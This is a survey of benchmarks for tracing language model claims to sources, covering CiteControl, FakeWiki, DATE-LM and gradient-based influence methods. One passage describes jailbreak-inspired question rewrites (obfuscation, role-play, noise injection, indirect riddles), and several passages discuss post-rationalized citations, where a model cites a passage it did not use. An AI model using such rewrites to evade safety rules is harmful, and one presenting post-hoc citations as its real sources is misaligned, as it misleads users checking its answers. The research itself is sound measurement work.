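# Benchmarks for methods that trace language model claims to their sources

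## What it means to attribute a claim to a source

In language model research, attribution means linking the statements in a model's output to the texts they come from. A reader may want these links to check an answer, and a developer may want them to trace an error to a bad training document. Benchmarks measure how well a method provides the links. This requires outputs whose correct sources can be established, and establishing those sources is much of the difficulty of the field.

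*Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the DR Congo, and a web search returns several numbered documents. Document 2 identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and document 4 reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. Answering the question requires combining the two, which researchers call multi-hop reasoning. If the model answers "28 March 2004" and cites documents 2 and 4, the user can check the answer fully. If it gives the same date but cites document 3 instead of document 2, the answer is still right but the evidence is incomplete, which Buchmann and Gurevych call a citation failure. If the model answers "1960", no combination of the documents could support it, so the error is in the answer. A benchmark that doesn't separate the last two cases counts answering errors as citation errors.

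A claim is a true-or-false statement in a model's output that someone can check against a source. In the example, the claim is that a coup took place in the Congolese capital on 28 March 2004. A source is the passage, document, web page, stretch of code or training document that a claim is attributed to. An attribution method is any procedure that takes a model's output and returns or ranks the sources of its claims. A distractor is a document that resembles the correct source but doesn't support the claim, as document 3 would be if it were about Kinshasa but never identified it as the capital.

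### Support and influence

A claim can "come from" a text in two different senses. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that two research communities had been using "attribution" for separate relations, and proposed a common framework for them.

A source supports a claim (called corroborative attribution) when a reader of the source could conclude that the claim is true. Support depends only on the claim and the source, so if a different model had written the same sentence about the coup, documents 2 and 4 would support it just as well.

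Influence (contributive attribution) holds when a particular model's output would have been different, or less likely, without the source. Worledge and colleagues define it for training documents by comparing the model with one trained without the document. Other researchers apply the same idea to the prompt by deleting a passage and seeing how the answer changes.

A citation can have either property without the other. Most models have probably learned in training that Kinshasa is the capital of the DR Congo. Such a model may well write the same answer without document 2, and a citation of document 2 would then have support but no influence. Buchmann and Gurevych still want the model to cite it, because the user needs it to check the answer. If the model were also given a travel article about Kinshasa's ministries and embassies that never used the word "capital", the article might make it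 more likely to answer Kinshasa, but nobody could conclude from the article that Kinshasa is the capital. A citation of the article would have influence but no support.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe a similar case in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then finds a passage that supports the answer and cites it. They call this post-rationalization. The citation is correct, and it looks the same as one from a model that took the answer from the passage. They therefore call a citation faithful only if the cited passage both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

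Influence is the harder of the two relations to define, because it depends on what counts as a "different" answer. Worledge and colleagues use the example of a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If the model would have answered "at least 3,000 kilometers" without a certain training document, the document changed the claim. If it would have answered "3,475,000 meters", the document changed only the wording. A measure based on the probability of the original words may register both changes, although a person auditing the answer would care only about the change in the claim.

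A model's earlier output also influences what it writes next. Once it has written "Kinshasa", that word helps to determine the date that follows. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how large this effect can be, using a common scoring technique on a small open model answering 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the total attribution and the question 25%. Somebody who took those scores as a measure of the prompt's influence would wrongly conclude that the prompt had mattered little. Nguyen proposes stating, with every influence score, which output it explains, what it holds fixed and which inputs were eligible for credit.

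### Where sources lie and how methods find them

The source of a claim can be in the prompt, on the web or in the training data. The prompt includes whatever the user pasted in and whatever the system added. In retrieval-augmented generation, the usual design for answering from documents, a search program fetches passages and adds them to the prompt before the model writes, so a web page often becomes part of the prompt. Training data is the least accessible of the three. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing the Data Trail* that a model's parameters carry no link back to the documents that shaped them, and that major developers keep the training data of their flagship models secret.

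A text can support a model's claim even if the model never processed it, but only text that the model processed, in the prompt or in training, can have influenced the claim. If a search engine finds a page after the model has finished writing, that page can be good evidence for the claim, but the citation gives no information about how the model produced the answer.

The simplest attribution method is to prompt the model to cite as it writes, putting a document number after each statement. A retriever can instead work on a finished answer. It uses a claim as a search query and returns the closest passages, measured either by shared words (BM25 is the standard formula) or by the similarity of numerical representations of the texts.

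Methods that try to measure influence intervene in the model or inspect its internals. *ContextCite* (2024) removes parts of the prompt in many combinations, records how the probability of the original answer changes, and fits a simpler model to those changes to score each part. Other methods add up the attention weights from the answer to each document. These weights determine how strongly each earlier word affects the processing of the current one. To trace an answer to training data, researchers compare gradients, which describe the small parameter changes that would make a text more probable. When the gradients of an answer and a training document point the same way, training on the document presumably pushed the model towards the answer.

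Research has concentrated on sources that the model or a search program can read directly. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) surveyed 134 papers and counted 126 approaches that use external text and 25 that rely on knowledge stored in the model's parameters. Of the approaches that use external text, 58% fetch documents before the model writes, 20% take them from the user's prompt, 18% search after the model writes, and 4% search while it is writing.

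A method that is good at finding support can be poor at finding influence. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested this on 5,415 simple facts, such as which country Carleton College is in, with 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences to search. They scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the position of the first supporting sentence, so a perfect score is 1. BM25 scored 0.592, and their own gradient method, TrackStar, scored 0.365. Then they trained an 8-billion-parameter model for one extra step on each sentence that a method had returned, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Here TrackStar did better, with a rise of 0.90% for its sentences and 0.41% for BM25's. Even the sentences known to contain the fact raised the probability by only 0.52%.

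Some of the influential texts contained no relevant fact. In a wider search of 365 million web passages, Chang and colleagues looked for the origins of the model's correct answer that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top passage was about a political scientist in California with the same first name. The model may have inferred a city from the name. These are estimates of influence, because the extra training step stands in for retraining the model without the document, which would have cost far too much. The two relations also moved closer together as the models grew. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the size of the gap in today's much bigger models is still an open question.

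### From human readers to automatic judges

The standard definition of support comes from the first version of *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (December 2021), which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023) later published in a journal under the same title. Under their standard, called "attributable to identified sources", a statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to P, s". The rater must first be able to understand the statement on its own. "He was 25 years old" fails this requirement until someone specifies that "he" is George Harrison and that the time is the release of his album *Wonderwall Music*. P may consist of several parts, and the listener may reason across them, so the date of the coup is attributable to documents 2 and 4 together. The test does not measure whether P itself is accurate.

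Human raters are expensive, and their work is hard to repeat. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen et al., 2023) introduced ALCE, the first reproducible benchmark for scoring citations automatically. A system receives a question and a large collection of passages, and has to find relevant ones, write an answer and cite passages for each statement. ALCE replaces the human rater with an entailment model, which is trained to detect whether one text follows from another. On questions from a Reddit forum for plain-language explanations, about half of the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 lacked full support. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT answered almost as accurately without passages as with them (38.3 against 40.4 on the benchmark's correctness score). But when a retriever added the citations afterwards, they fully supported only 26.7% of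 the statements, compared with 73.6% when the model was given the passages and cited them itself.

Rashkin's test relies on a listener's judgement and ALCE relies on an entailment model's, and these judgements vary. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that raters differ in background knowledge and strictness. For example, a source might give the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films, and the claim might be that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. A rater who knows that these films make up the trilogy and is willing to add up the times will accept the claim, but another rater may not.

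Human annotators also tire and make mistakes. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) examined four collections of summaries that humans had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to an article. One unsupported sentence is supposed to make the whole summary unfaithful, but the labels often tracked the average quality of the sentences. Zhang and colleagues picked out summaries that humans had passed but in which five language models all flagged the same sentence, and had an annotator reread a sample. The annotator found 61 of the 78 flagged sentences to be unsupported. This check also relies on human judgment, but the task is much narrower because the annotator judges one sentence at a time.

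Judge models, language models that decide whether a source supports a claim, also make errors. Buchmann and Gurevych cite evidence that the accuracy of automatic evaluators can drop to about 50% in complex cases. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) provides a test for judges, built from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) so that the correct verdict follows from the data. On simpler material, people and models agree well. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators and a judge model, compared in pairs, agreed on 89 to 91% of 70 clinical claims and the quotations offered for them. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judge models matched human annotators on 80 to 95% of claims. Some of the remaining disagreement came from differences in strictness, with one model rejecting 12 claims that an annotator had accepted.

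Agreement falls when the question is vaguer. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked experts which of several research reports they preferred overall, and the experts agreed with one another only 55% of the time. Judging a single citation is easier, and the high agreement figures make such judgements usable. These judgements are still weaker evidence than a source known beforehand, because a human and a model can agree and both be wrong. Even careful reading also can't show whether a source influenced the answer.

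### Sources known in advance

Benchmark makers avoid these problems by making sure they know the correct source before any model answers, for example by inventing the facts. For *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a collection of 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and concepts that do not exist, further trained nine open models on them, and then asked short questions about their contents. Unless the model makes a lucky guess, a correct answer must come from the matching article or one of the researchers' paraphrases of it. A fact about a real place such as Kinshasa could have come from thousands of documents. Even with invented facts, Li and colleagues treat influence as a separate question. They know which article contains the fact, but they do not measure how much that article, as opposed to its paraphrases, changed the model.

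Another way is to plant words in a source and see whether the citation changes. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then copied four words of that answer onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the model cited the cartoon summary instead. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citations for 9 to 15% of claims moved to the passage with the planted words. On a set based on web pages, 3% did. The model did not cite those passages for those claims without the planted words, so the words caused the change. Wallat and colleagues, who devised the test, had estimated that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized, but they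 used a much larger model and no such control, so the figures are hard to compare. The experiment shows that a few matching words can determine which source a model cites, but not whether the model had used the Ledger article the first time.

The remaining way is to use a record that somebody made for another purpose. One example is a published citation, in which a scientist names the paper that supports a sentence. Chang and colleagues used T-REx, a dataset that links facts to the Wikipedia sentences containing them, with about 2.5 sentences per fact. Such records cover real knowledge at a scale that is hard to match with invented examples, but they have errors and gaps. Software compiled T-REx, and some of its links are wrong. A scientist may cite one paper when five others would have supported the sentence equally well, and a method that returns one of those five will lose points for a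 correct answer.

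## Benchmarks that put the correct source in the prompt

Researchers can most easily determine the correct source in advance by putting it in the prompt, because they control the prompt's contents. They include a document that contains the answer to a question among others that don't, and ask the model to answer and cite. They then score the citations by comparing document numbers, without a human rater or a judge model.

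The most detailed example is CiteControl, which Buchmann and Gurevych built to study citation failures like the one about the coup in Kinshasa. They tested 18 models on it, from one with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-5.2, a leading model at the end of 2025.

### Choosing the questions and documents

A question is suitable only if software can check the answer and the dataset lists all the evidence. Buchmann and Gurevych found four datasets that they could use or adapt, and gave the model about 20 documents per question.

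For *RepliQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) paid writers to produce about 18,000 documents on imaginary people, places and events, such as a ransomware attack on a "Greenfield University". Other workers wrote questions after seeing only a summary, and a third group answered them from the full document and marked the paragraph that contained the answer. Monteiro and colleagues released the collection in five parts over a year to keep the later parts out of training data for longer. CiteControl's test questions come from the last part, released in June 2025.

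BoolQ-M is the only one of the four in which Buchmann and Gurevych replaced real names. They started from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, and had a language model swap the people, places and things for invented ones while keeping the logic and the correct answer. Without any passage, GPT-5.2 answered 83% of the original questions correctly but only 45% of the altered ones, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests it could no longer answer from memory. With the passages, each of the five models they compared did about equally well on both versions, so the replacements probably broke few questions.

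*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) uses real Wikipedia paragraphs and joins simple questions into chains in which each step depends on the previous answer. For example, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", quoted in *ConRAG* (2026), requires finding the place of death before looking up the currency. Of the 2,417 questions in the test set, 1,252 have two steps, 760 have three and 405 have four. Each step has one supporting paragraph.

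For *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 15 fictional news timelines of ten events each. Every event began as a list of 20 to 30 single-sentence facts. The model wrote each news article from a selection of those facts and each question from two of them, so the researchers know which articles contain the evidence. They compared the invented names with Wikipedia. They also had the model propose several incompatible continuations after each event and picked one at random, because the model might otherwise have retold a real news story under different names. They discarded 42.5% of the answerable questions because GPT-4o could not answer them from the chosen facts alone. Human annotators then agreed with the reference answer in 94% of 350 sampled cases.

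The four datasets differ in the type of reasoning they require and in whether the answer appears word for word in the evidence. Buchmann and Gurevych wanted to study both properties. A question may require a single document, a chain of documents (multi-hop), or a comparison of two facts, as when the model must calculate how many days passed between two events. In the Kinshasa example, the reader needs documents 2 and 4, but the date appears in document 4 and not in document 2.

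| Dataset | Documents | Evidence needed | Answer word for word in the evidence? | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | Invented | One paragraph | Yes | Other paragraphs of the same document, topped up from other documents |
| BoolQ-M | Wikipedia with invented names | One passage | No (yes/no answer) | Random passages from other questions |
| MuSiQue | Real Wikipedia | Chain of two to four paragraphs | Only in the last one | Wikipedia paragraphs, including ones chosen to be confusing |
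| NeoQA | Invented news | Chain of two articles, or two compared | In the last article of a chain; not for time spans | Articles from the same timeline |

The distractors largely determine how hard it is to find the evidence. In BoolQ-M they come from unrelated questions, so topic alone is enough to identify the right passage, and Dragon, a retriever that compares numerical representations of texts, found it essentially every time. In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) made their training data harder by taking distractors from the articles most similar to the source. They also reversed the usual order of construction by picking the evidence sentences first and then having a model write a question that those sentences answer, which saves the work of finding the evidence afterwards.

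### What invented names change

Replacing names and numbers in a real text is difficult because the new details must be consistent with each other. If an article reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must still add up, and a person's date of death must come after their date of birth. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote such rules by hand for *MemoReason*, which covers 100 Wikipedia excerpts with 12 questions each, then generated ten fictitious versions of every excerpt. A language model drafted the annotations and 15 people checked them. Almost half of the questions and answers needed correction, and the work took about 200 hours.

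The pairs allow a direct comparison of the same task with familiar and unfamiliar names. *SynthWorlds* (2025), which uses a similar design, defines the "knowledge advantage" as

KA = P_R − P_S

where P_R is a model's performance with real entities and P_S its performance with synthetic ones. In Tighidet and colleagues' experiment, all nine models did worse on the fictitious versions when the question required reasoning and the answer depended on the replaced names or numbers. The largest drop, for one model on one type of question, was 15.7 points. Yet when the models failed, they rarely gave the answer that was true of the real text. Familiarity seems to help them work with a document in some way other than supplying the answer. A benchmark of invented documents may therefore understate how well a model handles familiar material, even though it prevents the model from simply remembering.

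### Separating wrong answers from missing citations

Buchmann and Gurevych call a wrong answer, such as giving 1960 as the year of the coup, a response failure. They use filtered recall@k so that response failures don't lower the citation score.

Recall@k is the share of the correct documents that appear among the first k the model cites. Buchmann and Gurevych set k to the number of correct documents plus one, so a model can still get a perfect score after citing one wrong document, but not by citing every document. Filtered recall@k is the average of this score over the questions that the model answered correctly. An answer counts as correct in RepliQA and MuSiQue if its word-overlap score with the reference answer exceeds 0.7, and in the other two datasets if it matches the reference exactly.

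Suppose a model receives four questions that each need documents 2 and 4, so that k is 3:

- On question A it answers correctly and cites 2 and 4. Its recall is 1.
- On question B it answers correctly and cites 4, 3, 7 and 2, in that order. Document 2 comes too late to count, so its recall is 0.5.
- On question C it answers wrongly and cites 4. Its recall is 0.5.
- On question D it answers wrongly and cites 9. Its recall is 0.

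Unfiltered recall is the average of all four, (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. Filtered recall averages only A and B, (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. In Buchmann and Gurevych's first round of experiments, filtering raised the MuSiQue scores of seven of ten models by 11 to 14 points.

The drawback of filtered recall is that it scores each model on a different set of questions. In that first round, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a higher filtered recall on NeoQA than the 8-billion-parameter version (76.3% against 72.0%), but it answered 21% of the questions correctly, compared with 47% for the larger model. The smaller model's score may come mainly from easy questions, so filtered recall is best read alongside the share of correct answers.

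### Results by type of question

Citing a single document is nearly a solved problem. On RepliQA and BoolQ-M, models with 3 billion parameters or more generally reached a filtered recall above 95%, and GPT-5.2 made no citation errors on the questions it answered correctly. These results hold even on BoolQ-M, where the model cannot find the passage by looking for the words of its answer.

Every model did worse when the evidence was spread over several documents. Four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters scored 49 to 76% on MuSiQue and 61 to 81% on NeoQA. GPT-5.2 gave the right answer with incomplete evidence on 504 of the 2,417 MuSiQue questions and 138 of the 1,157 NeoQA questions.

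Models usually cited the paragraph that contained the final answer, and the documents they missed tended to come from early in the chain. In MuSiQue, the last paragraph contains on average 97% of the words in the correct answer, while the earlier paragraphs contain 7 to 12%, about the same as the distractors. A model that looks for text matching its answer therefore can't tell the earlier paragraphs from the distractors. To cite them, it has to keep track of the steps it took to reach the answer.

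A visible match between the answer and one article may even make citations worse. On NeoQA, most models cited better for time-span questions, where neither of the two evidence articles contains the answer, than for chain questions, where one of them does. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that the match draws the model to one article and makes it overlook the other. The evidence articles share about as many words with the question in both question types, so word overlap is unlikely to explain the difference.

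This fits the most common error on MuSiQue, which is stopping too early. On questions with incomplete citations, most models gave at least one citation too few, but for 14 of the 18 models, between 85 and 93% of the citations given were correct. Wrong citations were more frequent on NeoQA. Radevski and colleagues found the same pattern as on MuSiQue when they asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to pick out the sentences that support an answer. On HotpotQA, a multi-hop dataset, 87.6% of its picks were correct, but it found only 37.5% of the supporting sentences. On a single-document dataset, both figures were above 95%.

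Buchmann and Gurevych expected models to cite worse when they already knew the answer from training, because they would need the documents less. They asked each model the RepliQA and MuSiQue questions without documents, then compared citation quality on the questions it could answer and those it could not. Because a model can easily guess the answers to yes/no questions, for these they compared the original BoolQ with BoolQ-M. On RepliQA and in the BoolQ comparison, prior knowledge was associated with better citations for some models and worse ones for others. On MuSiQue it was clearly associated with better citations. A model that knows where Billy Giles died may find it easier to recognize the paragraph about his death as part of the chain. The questions a model already knows may also be easier, and this comparison does not separate the two explanations.

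### Other ways to find the source

Models often answer correctly without citing every relevant document. The information about the missing documents might still be in the model, or a separate search might recover it. Buchmann and Gurevych tested both ideas in Citention, a framework that scores every document in the prompt by several methods and can add the scores.

The retrievers, BM25 and Dragon, search the documents using the question and the answer. The attention-based methods use the model's own attention weights, which it computes in many parallel units called attention heads. ICR averages the weights from all the heads. QR uses only the 16 or 32 heads that gave the highest scores to the correct documents in a training sample. AT2 learns how much to weight each head so that the total predicts how much removing a document would change the probability of the answer. AT2 therefore estimates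 a document's influence on the answer, but Buchmann and Gurevych used it to look for documents that support the answer.

These are the filtered recall scores for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

| Method | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model cites for itself | 99.6 | 99.3 | 54.3 | 61.6 | 78.7 |
| BM25 | 98.7 | 70.2 | 49.6 | 75.6 | 73.5 |
| Dragon | 99.6 | 100.0 | 71.8 | 68.6 | 85.0 |
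| ICR | 100.0 | 89.6 | 61.7 | 60.6 | 78.0 |
| QR | 99.9 | 99.9 | 71.1 | 78.2 | 87.3 |
| AT2 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 72.7 | 57.6 | 82.5 |
| All combined | 99.9 | 100.0 | 80.9 | 86.0 | 91.7 |

The combination beat self-citation on average for all six models in this experiment. The gain was 13 points for Llama-3.1-8B and about 4.5 for Qwen3-32B, which was already good at citing. The methods complement each other because the retrievers use the question, which often contains words from the early steps of a chain, while attention helps most in identifying the document that contains the answer. Attention-based citation worked better on Llama models than on Qwen models. It also got worse when the model had written out its reasoning before answering, so Buchmann and Gurevych masked that text when computing the scores.

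Part of the ranking method's gain may come from the number of documents it returns. It always returns k documents, where k is one more than the number of correct ones. For a question with two correct documents, it returns three, at least one of which is wrong, and recall does not penalize the extra one. A model that generates its own citations often stops after one or two. Outside a benchmark, k could not be set this way, because nobody knows in advance how many documents a claim needs.

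Buchmann and Gurevych also tried the methods on questions about scientific articles and on summaries of US government reports. These tasks have no complete list of evidence, so the researchers used entailment models to check whether the two highest-scoring paragraphs supported each statement. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of supported statements was 53% with self-citation, 75% with the full combination and 76% with QR alone, so a good attention-based method may be enough for longer answers.

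### Limits of the design

The answers in these datasets are short, averaging about two words in MuSiQue and six in NeoQA, so all the citations in an answer belong to one statement. CiteControl's scores therefore give little information about how well a model writing a full page would decide which document supports which sentence.

The citations also point to whole paragraphs or articles. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the document and copy the exact words that support each claim. On a set of biomedical questions, Qwen3-8B scored 58 out of 100 for choosing documents but 6 for choosing passages. Some of the passage errors came from inexact copying. When software replaced each inexact quotation with the closest text in the cited document, the passage score rose, but only to 24.

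CiteControl's documents are tidier than real search results. They always include the evidence, whereas the original NeoQA also has many cases in which an article is missing and the model should decline to answer. Glockner and colleagues found that models often guessed in those cases. CiteControl also uses one fixed set of documents per question, although their order can matter a great deal. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026) tested different positions for the two relevant documents among the 18 in MuSiQue prompts. One model answered 30% of the questions correctly when both were among the first six documents, 19% when both were in the middle, and 22% when there was one in each place. Zhang, Meng and Collier measured answers, but citations can also favour documents near the start. In Yeginbergen and colleagues' biomedical test, 82% of the citations went to the first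 two of five documents.

The longest prompts in CiteControl, those from NeoQA, contain fewer than 6,000 words of source text. In *Ref-Long* (2025), models must list every document in a long prompt that refers to a given item, and leading models of the time did poorly at lengths far below their official limits. In *L-CiteEval*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended prompts to as many as 48,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by adding text from other examples. To avoid interfering with the answer, they kept only filler that shared at most five named entities with the original. But they scored the citations with an entailment model, so they lost the advantage of comparing them with a known list.

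None of these scores measure whether the model used the document it cited. Without any articles, GPT-5.2 chose the correct option out of six on 47% of NeoQA questions, compared with 17% for random guessing. It also knew some of the MuSiQue answers from training. Post-rationalized citations can therefore get the same filtered recall as citations of documents that the model used. Distinguishing the two requires a test like Khan and Bhuyan's, which uses planted words.

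## Benchmarks that put the correct source in the training data

A model may answer from what it learned in training, as GPT-5.2 could on some MuSiQue questions. An attribution method then has to search the training data for the source, and training data is far larger than any prompt. CiteControl gives a model about 20 documents per question. Hohensinner and colleagues report that FineWeb, a collection of web text for training language models, contains up to 15 trillion tokens.

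Influence is also harder to test. A researcher can delete a document from a prompt and rerun the model within seconds, but deleting one from the training data means retraining the model. Measuring every document's influence this way would take one training run per document. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) points out that even approximate versions of the test need hundreds of runs. Removing one document may also have no visible effect, because other documents often contain the same fact.

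Benchmark makers avoid much of this work by further training an existing model on a small set of documents that they wrote or altered. They know which documents contain each fact, the set is small enough to search completely, and another training run takes only hours.

### FakeWiki and its altered copies

Li and colleagues built FakeWiki, a collection of invented articles, for DataDignity. Because the facts are invented, the source of each answer is known, but it can also be very easy to find. If only one article is about a certain fictional bridge, a search for the bridge's name will return that article whether or not it says who designed the bridge. Li and colleagues wanted a test that such a search would fail.

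Three language models wrote the articles, each up to 500 words long. Li and colleagues removed near-duplicates and had a language model discard any title it took to be real, which left 3,537 articles. Each article has five questions of up to 20 words, with answers of up to five words. It also has three kinds of altered copies:

- A paraphrase keeps the facts but changes the wording and structure.
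- A retro-generated document hides the answers in an article on an unrelated topic, for example in a footnote or a picture caption.
- An anti-document keeps the topic and most of the wording but changes or drops the facts needed to answer the questions.

A method gets credit for returning the original article, a paraphrase or a retro-generated document, but not an anti-document. Giving credit for retro-generated documents is questionable, because they may contain the answer without supporting the claim. The instructions for writing them forbid any mention of the question and ask for each answer to be disguised, for example as a synonym or a mild pun, so a reader would often be unable to conclude from the document that the claim is true.

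Li and colleagues then trained nine open models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters each, on this text for three passes, leaving the questions out of the training data. They asked each question in its original form and in four variants inspired by tricks for getting around a model's safety rules. "Obfuscate" uses a substitution table to replace many of the main words with unrelated ones. "RolePlay" presents the question as coming from someone such as a historian. "NoiseInjection" puts rambling text before the question, and "Indirect" turns the question into, for example, a hypothetical scenario or a riddle.

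The attribution method receives the model's response, and sometimes the question, and ranks all the documents. Its score is

Recall@10 = responses with at least one correct document in the first ten / all responses.

This score requires only one correct document, unlike CiteControl's recall, so a method that ranks the original article tenth and misses every paraphrase still gets the full score for that response.

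### Results on FakeWiki

Li and colleagues compared eleven retrievers with two methods of their own. For each candidate document, SteerFuse averages the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it reads. It then compares this average with the numbers that the model's output layer associates with the words of the response. The comparison gives a rough estimate of whether pushing the model's internal state towards the document would make the response more likely. SteerFuse combines this estimate with an ordinary text-similarity score.

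ScoringModel is a small neural network that learns to match responses with their sources. Li and colleagues trained it on responses about 80% of the articles, using anti-documents among the wrong examples, and tested it on the rest. These are the average Recall@10 scores over the nine models, in percent:

| Form of the question | Best retriever | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
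| Obfuscate | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| RolePlay | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| NoiseInjection | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

Li and colleagues picked the best of the eleven retrievers separately for each model and each form of question, so the retrievers' figure is generous. ScoringModel still beat the best retriever in 41 of 45 cases. But ScoringModel was trained on thousands of responses with known sources, which an auditor of a commercial model would not have.

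The low scores on indirect questions have two possible causes. The riddle shares fewer words with the article, which makes the search harder. The model may also have responded to the riddle without answering the question inside it, in which case there was no fact to trace.

The results also depend on the model that wrote the responses. On the four reworded forms, ScoringModel's lead over the best retriever ranged from 2.4 points for TinyLlama-1.1B to 26.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues suggest that the activations of larger models contain more information about sources. However, ScoringModel scored almost the same for Llama-3.1-8B (51.1) and Llama-3.2-1B (49.2). Its lead was bigger for the larger model mainly because the best retriever scored only 24.2 there, compared with 44.4 for the smaller one.

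Some of these retrieval scores are puzzling. The MiniLM retriever, which searched with the question and response together, scored 29 to 41% on original questions for the four models with the largest leads and 61 to 77% for the other five. SteerFuse, which adds its activation score to the same text similarity, scored 58 to 77% on those four models. Yet Li and colleagues report that combining the two scores improved on the better one by only 2.0 points on average, and that about 96% of the gain came from the text similarity. I suspect the pattern comes from a difference in how the baseline was run rather than from model size, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

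### How an influence function scores a document

SteerFuse and ScoringModel look for documents that support a response. An influence function estimates how the probability of an answer would change if a document had counted for more or less in training, without training the model again. Like the gradient methods described earlier, it gives a document a high score when the document's gradient and the answer's point the same way. Both are gradients of the loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the text. The score of document d for answer q is

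score(d, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d),

where g stands for a gradient and H, called the Hessian, describes how the gradient itself changes as the parameters move. Multiplying by the inverse of H gives more weight to directions in which the loss is nearly flat, because a document can move the parameters further in those directions.

H has one row and one column per parameter, so for a model with 8 billion parameters it would have about 64 billion billion entries. Practical methods therefore approximate it, as EK-FAC does layer by layer, or leave it out. Grad Dot leaves it out and multiplies the two gradients. Grad Sim also divides by their lengths, so that only their directions count. Storing the gradients is also difficult. Chang and colleagues compressed each one to about 65,000 numbers for TrackStar, and the index for 365 million passages still took 87 terabytes.

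Dividing by the gradients' lengths can change which document ranks first. In a model with two parameters, an answer might have the gradient (2, 1), a short, relevant document (1, 1), and a long, mostly irrelevant one (10, −12). Grad Dot gives the short document 2 + 1 = 3 and the long one 20 − 12 = 8, so the long one ranks first. Grad Sim gives them 0.95 and 0.23, so the short one ranks first. When Chang and colleagues searched web passages, multiplying gradients without this correction often returned long, irrelevant texts. The correction raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.003 to 0.252.

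### The word-overlap shortcut

Gradient methods did badly on early fact-tracing tests, partly because of the tests themselves. Jiao and colleagues reran one of them, FTRACE, with 285 facts, ten supporting examples for each and 5,000 unrelated examples. In one question, the model has to name an American sitcom that ran on NBC for eleven seasons from September 16, 1993. A search for those words easily finds a text with the same details. BM25, which matches words, had a Recall@50 of 78 to 87% on three models, while the best gradient method for each model reached 17 to 26%.

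FakeWiki uses paraphrases and anti-documents to counter this shortcut. For DATE-LM, Jiao and colleagues used false facts instead. They chose 20 entities, such as Microsoft and Rome, and collected short facts that each had one of these entities as the answer. In half of the training examples for each entity, they replaced that entity with another. For example, they changed the origin of caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, from Italy to Canada. Adding 3,000 unrelated facts brought the training set to 5,473 examples.

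The models were then tested on facts held back from training. In one example, a model completes "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada" instead of "Italy". Judging by this example, the correct sources are the training examples that also replace "Italy" with "Canada", such as the one about the cheese. These share little with the answer except the word "Canada", so BM25 has much less to match.

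The table below gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Rep Sim is a baseline that compares the model's internal representations of the texts. LESS is another gradient method. The last column gives the share of false answers that remained after Jiao and colleagues removed each method's ten top-ranked examples per entity and retrained the model.

| Method | Recall@50 | Mean reciprocal rank | False answers left after removal |
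|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 31.3% | 0.826 | 27.3% |
| Rep Sim | 62.5% | 0.965 | 20.2% |
| Grad Dot | 22.6% | 0.303 | 32.5% |
| Grad Sim | 62.6% | 0.970 | 1.0% |
| LESS | 49.1% | 0.991 | 23.0% |

Grad Sim also found far more of the correct examples than BM25 on the two smaller models. On the largest model, however, Grad Dot did worse than BM25, and Rep Sim, which uses no gradients, tied with Grad Sim. Jiao and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they conclude that attribution methods consistently beat the baselines. BM25 still usually placed a correct example at or near the top, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.826, so the swaps weakened the word-overlap shortcut but didn't remove it.

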